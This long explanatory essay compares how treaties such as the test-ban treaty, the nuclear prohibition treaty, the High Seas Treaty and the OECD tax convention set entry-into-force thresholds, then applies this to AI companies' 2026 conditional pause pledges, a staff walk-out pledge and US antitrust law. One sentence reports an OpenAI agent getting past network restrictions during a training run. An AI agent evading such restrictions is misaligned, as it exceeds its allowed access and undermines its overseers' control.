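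These cases support the view that penalties and benefits account for much of an agreement's effect once a threshold has brought it into force. But they are the cases that supporters of this view choose to cite, and in several of them compliance cost little. Oran Young, who studies international environmental agreements, is cautiously optimistic about finding out what makes them effective, but warns that the available methods have obvious and subtle limitations. Testing the view would require a version of Kyoto with a trade ban or a version of Montreal without one, and no government has tried either.

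## Treaties that named the states required or only counted signatures

Montreal, Kyoto and Paris each required a minimum number of members and a minimum share of emissions or consumption. Other treaties have used simpler conditions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when every state on a fixed list has ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 required ratification by any fifty states, and when it took effect in 2021, no nuclear-armed state had joined.

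### Forty-four vetoes

Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), each member would promise not to set off any nuclear explosion and to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) calls the article setting this condition probably the most important after the ban itself.

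The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, began work on the treaty in January 1994. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the 44 are the members of the Conference that had nuclear power reactors or research reactors. A state with a reactor has some of the knowledge and material it would need for a bomb, so this criterion covered the states most likely to have something to test. These included the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Pakistan and Israel, and the criterion covered them without accusing any state. It also covered states that few people worried about, such as Bangladesh, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which are among the ratifiers listed in *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Until it ratified, each of these three had the same veto over the treaty's entry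 into force as the United States.

India objected to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty partly because the text made India's ratification a condition for entry into force, and it blocked the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September 1996. The adopted text kept the condition, so India can still prevent the treaty from entering into force.

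By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine listed states whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

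The length of the list discourages each holdout from ratifying. Suppose a holdout cares only about whether its ratification would bring the treaty into force, which also requires the other eight to ratify. If it gives each of them an even chance and thinks they decide independently, the chance that all eight ratify is 1 in 256. It would have to be about 92% sure of each one for that chance to reach one half.

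A holdout could ratify in case the others do, but ratifying has some drawbacks even if they don't. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed or ratified a treaty should not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and a nuclear test would plainly do so. A government may also have to overcome opposition at home. An American president needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

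A state that ratifies early can wait years for a treaty that never takes effect, as Russia did for 23 years before revoking its ratification. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that Moscow wanted the same status as Washington, which had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Because it was not in force, Russia had to do neither, and it remains a signatory.

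The states that have ratified the treaty hold regular conferences to press the holdouts, but they cannot waive the requirement that every listed state ratify. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that the number of holdouts has risen from eight to nine since the 2023 conference.

### Most states stopped testing anyway

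Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to run the treaty, told the General Assembly in 2026 that more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions had taken place since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. All the known explosions since the treaty opened for signature came from the three listed states that have never signed it. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

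The treaty's monitoring system, a worldwide network of stations and laboratories that look for signs of a nuclear explosion, is also running. Kommersant's fact sheet *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* reports that more than 90% of the 337 planned facilities are operating. A preparatory commission in Vienna has been building the network since 1997, without waiting for the 44 ratifications. On-site inspections, however, can begin only when the treaty is in force.

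The treaty accounts for only part of the restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. The countries that had tested most also had selfish reasons to stop. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up. A country with a lead in nuclear knowledge may therefore do best when nobody tests, which would make its position closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

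Russia currently pledges not to test nuclear weapons as long as the United States does not, a promise it made when it revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). This pledge supports restraint, unlike the circular pledges of AI companies, because both countries had stopped testing three decades earlier and the promise gives each a reason not to resume.

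The restraint is fragile. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others missiles, and that his vice president and defence secretary did not clear it up. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and said Russia should answer any test with proportionate measures.

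There is also some doubt about whether every country has stopped nuclear testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports an American experiment meant to make it easier to detect decoupled tests, in which a device is set off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. The record of restraint is therefore solid for large explosions and less certain for small ones.

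A lower bar might have added less than it seems. If any sixty ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have taken effect within a few years, binding Britain and France and making inspections possible. But the three countries that went on to test would have been outside it, along with the United States and China. Russia might not have ratified without the named list, which assured it that it would not be bound while the United States stayed free.

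### Fifty states without the bomb

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possessing, testing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It needed ratification by any fifty states to take effect. The fiftieth ratification came in October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, three and a half years after its adoption.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Two members, South Africa and Kazakhstan, once had nuclear weapons on their territory but gave them up in the 1990s. For most of the others, joining meant renouncing something they did not have or want. They had little to lose if the nuclear powers did not join, so the threshold gave them little protection.

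Members have other duties they can carry out without the nuclear powers. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) lists helping victims, cleaning up contaminated land and encouraging more states to join. These duties matter in a country like Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at one site. Supporters also hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons less respectable and so put pressure on the states that have them. That is possible, but it would be slow and hard to measure. If the treaty had required the nuclear powers to ratify, it would not have entered into force.

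When a treaty only counts signatures, the states with the least to give up can meet the threshold first. An AI agreement that took effect once fifty companies had signed would have the same weakness, since fifty companies that train no frontier models could sign it while giving up almost nothing.

### Sixty states for the high seas

A plain count worked better for the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in the waters that belong to no country, nearly two thirds of the ocean (OSPAR, 2026). Governments adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023, after almost two decades of talks, and it needed sixty ratifications to take effect. IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* records that Palau ratified first, in January 2024. Morocco and Sierra Leone ratified on 19 September 2025, taking the total to 61, and the treaty took effect 120 days later, on 17 January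 2026.

The High Seas Treaty took effect about 28 months after it opened for signature. Recent environmental treaties have taken four years on average, according to IDDRI's *The high seas biodiversity treaty*. States kept joining after the threshold was met. IFAW's *High Seas Treaty enters into force, a historic leap for ocean protection* (2026) reports that more than 80 had joined by the day the treaty took effect.

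The count suits this problem because much of the treaty is useful without any particular state. Members can create protected areas, assess the environmental effects of their own projects and share marine technology with poorer countries. Each new member adds something, and no single outsider can undo what the others have done. The treaty is closer to the variant of the five-lab game in which every pausing lab adds a little.

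However, a protected area binds only members, so its value for fish depends on whether the countries with large distant-water fleets join. Sixty coastal states that fish mainly in their own waters could have brought the treaty into force without changing much on the high seas.

### A tax convention that one state could block

The convention on "Amount A" would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinational companies that make sales there, even if the companies have their headquarters elsewhere. Governments negotiated it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which published the text in October 2023.

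The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* would share a quarter of a company's profit above 10% of its revenue among the countries where it sells. A company with revenue of 100 billion euros and profit of 30 billion would have 5 billion shared. In return, members would give up their digital services taxes, which fall mainly on technology companies.

The convention needed ratification by thirty states that together held at least 600 points out of a thousand. Its annex assigns the points according to how many of the companies have their parent company in each place.

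| Jurisdiction | Points |
|---|---|
| United States | 486 |
| China | 94 |
| Hong Kong | 88 |
| France | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 49 |
| Japan | 47 |
| Germany | 45 |
| Switzerland | 34 |
| Ireland | 21 |
| Nine others together | 79 |
| Everyone else | 0 |

The points add up to 999, presumably because of rounding. Without the United States, the others have 513 points in total, 87 short of the required 600. Any other jurisdiction could drop out and leave well over 600, so no other has a veto. The clause sets only a number of states and a number of points, but it has almost the same effect as "thirty states, including the United States". The United States would have needed only 114 more points, which China with Hong Kong could have supplied.

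The thirty-state requirement gave some influence to countries with no points. Only seventeen states have points, if Hong Kong counts with China, so at least thirteen ratifications had to come from countries where none of the companies are based. These are among the countries that wanted to tax the profits.

A lower threshold would have removed the American veto but given one to other jurisdictions. At 500 points, the rest could have gone ahead without the United States, with 13 points to spare. Any of eleven jurisdictions could then have blocked the convention by also staying out. The smallest of these by points were India, the Netherlands and Spain, with 15 each. Kyoto had a similar problem after the United States left.

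The American veto also reflected how much the convention depended on the United States. The convention works only if a company's home country gives up some tax on the profits that other countries start taxing. If the United States had stayed outside, American companies could have paid tax on the same profits twice, and their government would probably have retaliated. A rule that let the other countries start without the United States might have produced only a trade dispute.

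Once both conditions were satisfied, the ratifying states would have met to decide whether and when the convention should begin. The decision required a majority of them, holding at least 600 points between them. The United States could therefore have ratified and still blocked the start. If the states did not agree, they would have met again every six months. A second vote protects members from an agreement that looks ineffective when they meet, but it also gives a pivotal party another chance to bargain.

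Unlike Paris, the convention also had a lapse clause, under which it would end if a withdrawal left the remaining members with fewer than 550 points. The gap between 600 and 550 would let a small member leave without ending the convention. If the United States left, at most 513 points would remain, so the convention would end. No member could announce its withdrawal in the first five years, however, and a withdrawal would need more than a year to take effect.

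Governments also used the same numbers in a temporary promise to freeze new digital services taxes. According to EY's *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023), the freeze depended on thirty jurisdictions with 60% of the parent companies signing the convention by the end of 2023. But the convention was still not open for signature on 30 October, so the condition had little chance of being met.

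The negotiators came close to agreeing on a text, with only one jurisdiction objecting to its adoption in June 2024, according to an OECD report to finance ministers. But OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* had already noted that American ratification would need two thirds of the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Future Global Tax Talks Must Clearly Define the Problem to Solve* argues that the plan was effectively dead once Congress learned in 2022 that it would cost the United States revenue. Trump ended American participation on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US implementation of OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to implement Amount A*.

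By mid-2026 governments were discussing digital taxation again but were not trying to revive the convention, according to *Tax Take* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* (Pinner, 2026) reports that in October they asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. The points prevented the other countries from going ahead without renegotiating the clause, but did not cause the American refusal.

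### Choosing between a list, a count and a share

| Agreement | What it needed | Who could block it alone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | each of the 44 | not in force after 30 years |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty | any 50 states | nobody | in force, no nuclear-armed members |
| High Seas Treaty | any 60 states | nobody | in force |
| Amount A convention | 30 states with 600 of 999 points | the United States | abandoned |

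A treaty that names the states that must join before it takes effect, even if it names only China, gives certainty about who will be bound, but it also gives each named state a veto. A treaty that requires only a certain number of states takes effect quickly because no single state can block it, but it may leave out the states that matter most. Requiring parties that together hold a set share of some total falls between the two, and it works more like a named list the more unequally that total is divided.

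The five labs of unequal size, which hold 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of the group's compute, illustrate the difference. Suppose the aim is to cover at least 65 percent of that compute.

- If the agreement names the two largest labs, it covers at least 65 percent whenever it starts, but either of them can stop it.
- If it requires any three labs, nobody has a veto, but the three smallest could start it with 35 percent.
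- If it requires 65 percent of compute, only the largest lab has a veto. If the 25 percent lab refuses, the 20 percent and 5 percent labs can replace it.

The share threshold achieves the same coverage as the list, but one fewer party can block the agreement. If five labs had equal shares, a 65 percent threshold would be the same as requiring any four of them.

A treaty can also require only some of the states on its list to ratify. If the test-ban treaty had required any 36 of its 44 listed states, it would have been in force since 2012, when Indonesia became the 36th to ratify. But such a rule would count Colombia and the United States equally. A threshold based on a share of a total avoids that problem if the parties can agree on what to measure. Reactors were easy to count, and the tax negotiators wrote the points into the text to prevent last-minute disputes.

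Any fixed list or table also goes out of date. Countries that built their first reactors after 1996 are not in Annex 2. The tax convention let its members update the points, but only after it had been running for years. A list of names for AI would go out of date much faster than a list of states with reactors, because a company can join the frontier or fall behind within a year or two.

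## The conditional promises AI companies and their staff made in 2026

The clause that sets when a treaty takes effect contains a list of names, a count or a share. None of the AI companies' 2026 promises to slow down together has such a clause. Most depend on what "other developers" or "the industry" will do, without specifying who those are or how many would be enough. The proposal that came closest to a proper trigger concerned the companies' employees, but it left the numbers blank.

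### Anthropic's changing offer

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise from a new version of the policy. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

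That rule would work badly if every company adopted it. At most one company can have a significant lead, so at most one would have to stop, and its rivals would catch up during the pause. Once the lead was gone, its duty to pause would end, whether or not the safeguards were ready. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule may seldom apply.

In June Anthropic said that once developers had systems for verifying that their rivals had really slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier" did so too. The word "expect" makes this a forecast of the company's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. Other developers' restraint would also count only once the verification systems existed.

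Reporters disagreed about which other developers Anthropic meant. Fortune (2026) presumed they were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, all of them American. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) took them to be companies in several countries, above all the United States and China. The essay supports Geo's reading, since Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause needs labs in "multiple countries". But Anthropic did not specify in the essay whether it would stop if OpenAI and Google did and xAI did not, or which Chinese company would have to join.

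Anthropic made one unconditional promise, to research the systems that a credible pause needs and to talk with policymakers and other AI companies in the following months.

By November it was doubtful whether the June offer still stood. Anthropic had written in June that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing" and that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave reasons for calling a pause undesirable, and only one of them, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, would disappear if every rival, including Chinese ones, verifiably stopped.

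He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He did not mention rivals in that promise, but the company alone would judge whether the condition had been met.

### The July letter, the September essay and the White House accord

The July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, made no promises, so it avoided the circular pledge. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers included Amodei and several chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Soon afterwards, Mowshowitz put the number of signers at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

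The letter matters mostly for its number of signers. Anyone at these companies who wants a slowdown now knows that more than a thousand colleagues were willing to say something similar in public. The letter is much weaker evidence of how many would make sacrifices, because the signers did not have to change anything about their own work.

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

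1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check that it follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

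Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The other steps depend on other parties. Amodei did not say how many companies the second step requires, and he did not make any step conditional on completing the previous one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within days. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, while saying that pacing does not mean stopping. The news agency ANI reported that he also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Anthropic therefore acted first, and its closest rival promised to follow, without any threshold. But letting in evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with losing months of training, and it doesn't reduce a company's lead, so OpenAI's promise is little evidence of whether a rival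 would match a real slowdown.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to regulate themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. All six companies accepted the same terms on the same day, which is what a participation threshold is meant to achieve. But the terms did not require any company to slow down, so none had reason to fear signing alone.

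### A common limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. He wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure means a more capable model. Developers would then commit to "common limits" that none would cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

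He also published some of OpenAI's measurements, reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Suppose the developers set the limit at 0.70. Each would know which training run would break the agreement, and the dispute over how dangerous a given model is would matter less. That resembles the version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game in which players knew exactly where the danger point lay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. (METR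 is a non-profit that tests AI models.)

Pachocki listed weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different test data, so 0.70 at OpenAI may not be equivalent to 0.70 at Google. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could keep improving its models while staying within the limit.

The conditions for joining and for lifting the limit are vaguer still. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the chief scientist did not specify the milestone that would lift the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. He suggested a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would keep to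 a limit that only Google had accepted.

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Tech Trenches' summary, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and it asked every frontier lab to share that preference. Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body in the commitment.

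The table sets these statements against the five things a condition must settle.

| Statement | Who counts | How much is enough | Who keeps the register | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | developers "at or near the frontier" in several countries | not stated | nobody | slow down or pause, for no stated time | systems that do not exist yet |
| Amodei's second step, September | frontier companies in democratic countries | not stated | not stated | keep common standards and limits on the rate of progress | embedded evaluators |
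| White House accord, September | six named companies | all six signed together | the White House | set up internal controls | an outside auditor |
| Pachocki, November | AI developers | not stated | not stated | stay within a limit until a milestone | not stated |
| Altman and Brockman, November | every frontier lab | not stated | nobody | never build superintelligence at the price of control | nobody |

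The accord has the fewest gaps and requires the least. None of the statements that involve real restraint specifies the required level, which is the easiest of the five things to write down.

### What the companies did without waiting

Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed some of their work in 2026 without asking others to do the same. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

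The delay Amodei announced in November moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if the safety work is not good enough by then. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files needed to copy it, and to improve its alignment.

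People disagree about how much this slows AI development. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. Their estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them in the postponed run.

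Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group expects this to matter more. If Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

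Outsiders have trouble confirming any of this. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim, if false, would tempt a whistleblower to come forward.

Tech Trenches offers better evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic exempts safety and security work from the 14-day rule and decides for itself which work is exempt, and that no outsider is responsible for checking.

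Embedded evaluators could do that job. METR's researchers spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This shows that outsiders can measure a company's pace from the inside. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they could not see.

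Costly restraint helps outsiders distinguish a company that will stop from one that only talks about stopping. The cost here seems to have been small. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. The acts suggest that a company can afford to delay alone for weeks, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave in a joint pause of a year.

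### If enough colleagues sign

A proposal published in May 2026 called for a staff pledge with N signers at each lab and K months away from capability work. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

The plan is to first survey researchers on which version of the pledge, if any, they would accept, and use the answers to help set N and K. A website would then collect pledges. Stopping could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety projects.

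The author suggested counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring all seven gives each lab's staff a veto. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only 21% of the time. A rule requiring at least five of the seven would succeed 85% of the time, but it might leave out the two labs most eager to race.

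A commenter raised the same worry about labs left out. They estimated from capability scores that the least trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a one-year pause would need staff from xAI. The author replied that xAI and Meta were on the list. Chinese researchers would be harder to recruit, because their government may watch them more closely and China has fewer precedents for this kind of collective action.

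Anonymity conflicts with verification. The website would publish a running total for each lab without naming it, for instance 27 people at organisation A, 98 at B and 125 at C. This protects the signers, but a researcher who sees that A is far short of the target doesn't know whether A is her employer, and so whether her signature is among the most needed.

The organisers must also check that each signer works at a lab, or anyone could set off the walk-out with false names. Checking work email addresses would confirm this, but it creates a record that an employer might obtain, and the author doubted that any method is free of risk. People who change jobs would have to withdraw their pledge, since they no longer count towards their old lab's total. After the trigger, anonymity is a problem again, because nobody can check whether unnamed signers have stopped work.

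Signers could lose their jobs. The author cited Marco Polo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which suggests that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in America had studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some of them are on H-1B visas and would have 60 days to find another sponsor if dismissed. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but it may not cover a protest about a product's danger to the public. It generally does not protect employees who come to work but refuse part of their duties, although that was the mildest option on the list.

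The threshold N has to be high enough to protect the signers as well as to make the stoppage effective. A lab can dismiss five people far more easily than five hundred, and a pledge that takes effect only above N spares signers the risk of walking out in a small group. The pledge does not protect them if their names leak before the threshold is reached.

The same commenter also described a worst case in which progress depends more on a lab's resources than on its researchers, so a walk-out would barely slow the work. The author thought the labs still needed their researchers, but that the researchers might be losing this leverage. Anthropic's figures support that concern. By the company's own index, its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. A stoppage by the people who direct AI agents would still slow the work, but by less with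 each new model.

The author proposed the plan for someone else to run. She argued that even a pledge that never reached N would show how many researchers were willing to risk something. If hardly anyone signed, that would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

### An excuse to carry on?

Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic would never have to keep its June pledge, and the same complaint applies to most of the companies' conditional statements. A company that says it would stop if others did can race while sounding reluctant. Tech Trenches thinks the November measures, which no longer depend on rivals, are flawed because each lasts only until Anthropic is satisfied.

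Anthropic's defenders say a lab can refuse to stop alone and still be sincere in offering to stop if others do. A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave an example. Suppose a lab thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the lab leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. If a joint pause would raise the chance to 90%, the lab should want one, and "we will stop if they do" would honestly describe its position.

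Every lab can use this argument. If OpenAI and Anthropic each believe that the world is safer with themselves in front, both keep going, and at least one of them is wrong. The argument also doesn't justify leaving the condition vague. A lab that wants the 90% should try to make the condition easy to meet by naming the companies it is waiting for and offering them a text to sign. It would lose nothing if they refused. By that test, Anthropic's work on evaluators counts in its favour, though it counts against all the labs that none has named a number after six months of essays and statements.

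Critics also see a commercial motive. Fortune remarked on the timing of the June essay, which Tech Trenches says came out three days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE called the essay strategic marketing to investors, and Geo News reported that White House officials and others in the industry saw it as a way to slow rivals under the cover of safety. When the July letter came out, The AI Daily Brief listed similar complaints, including regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The newsletter saw merit in these and in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

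Tech Trenches makes the most detailed regulatory capture argument, which is that the testing, evaluators and waiting periods Amodei wants are a minor expense for a company that has just raised 81 billion dollars, but a heavy one for a smaller company trying to reach the frontier. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and the full text surfaced three days later. Under the draft, a court could stop a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an immediate threat of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of causing over a billion dollars in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

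Amodei's November essay argued that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. He objected to Amodei's broader strategy of staying in the race and setting a good example, because a leading company also pushes its rivals to go faster.

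Regulation does burden smaller companies, though a law aimed only at labs near the frontier would exempt most of them. The regulatory capture argument is also weaker against a slowdown than against testing rules, because a limit on progress holds back the leader most, unless the followers have to stop at a lower level.

Another objection is that nobody could enforce a pause. SiliconANGLE's analyst thought tracking scattered computers and private data centres would be far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities, and that countries might ignore the pause and take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the June proposal an extremely complex arms control process. Anthropic agrees that the problem is hard, but replied that countries have built verification systems before, for example under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range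 missiles. It admitted that this took decades and that there is less time now.

### Why American law may forbid a joint pause

Antitrust law gives the companies one excuse for not coordinating that does not depend on their motives. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Under the Sherman Act, executives can go to prison for an illegal agreement to limit output, and anyone it harmed can recover triple damages.

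Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an American engineering society's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh the argument, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and private firms could not decide otherwise for their own industry. AI companies that agreed to stop training because training was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

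A court might treat a training pause more leniently than a plain cut in output, because the companies would go on selling their existing models. But an agreement to hold back research can also break antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's largest carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The carmakers settled. In the government's view, the joint slowdown had left the public breathing dirtier air, which is a fair reason not to exempt every agreement to slow research.

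Common safety standards are easier to defend under competition law. Courts usually weigh an industry standard's benefits against its harm to competition, provided that the process for setting it is fair and relies on expert judgement. An agreement not to release models without certain protections looks like such a standard, while an agreement not to train for six months looks like a cartel. Pachocki's limit is between the two, since it sets a level of capability that no company may pass until the industry has better safeguards.

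The Sherman Act also undermines the main attraction of an assurance contract, that signing has no consequences if too few others sign. The offence is the agreement itself, and the Supreme Court held long ago that prosecutors need not show that anybody carried it out. Companies that signed a pause might therefore risk prosecution even if the threshold was never reached. Even a small risk of this kind can make a company refuse to sign if it doubts that enough others will.

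A public conditional pledge could also carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told analysts on a conference call that the company would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. No authority is known to have treated an AI safety pledge this way, and a pledge about safety is easier to defend than one about prices. But a careful lawyer would still advise a company to keep its offer vague, which would lead to statements much like those of 2026.

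The companies have several ways of reducing the risk:

- They can lobby together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. The July letter and the calls for legislation are safe for this reason.
- They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.
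- They can register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees a more lenient test in court and limits damages. This suits shared safety research. The protection does not extend to most promises to give up other research, so it would not cover a pause.
- They can ask for a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. A company that acts under one has a defence against antitrust claims, and the government used this power in 2020 so that firms could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The Attorney General must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and officials would have to argue that a pause serves the national defence.

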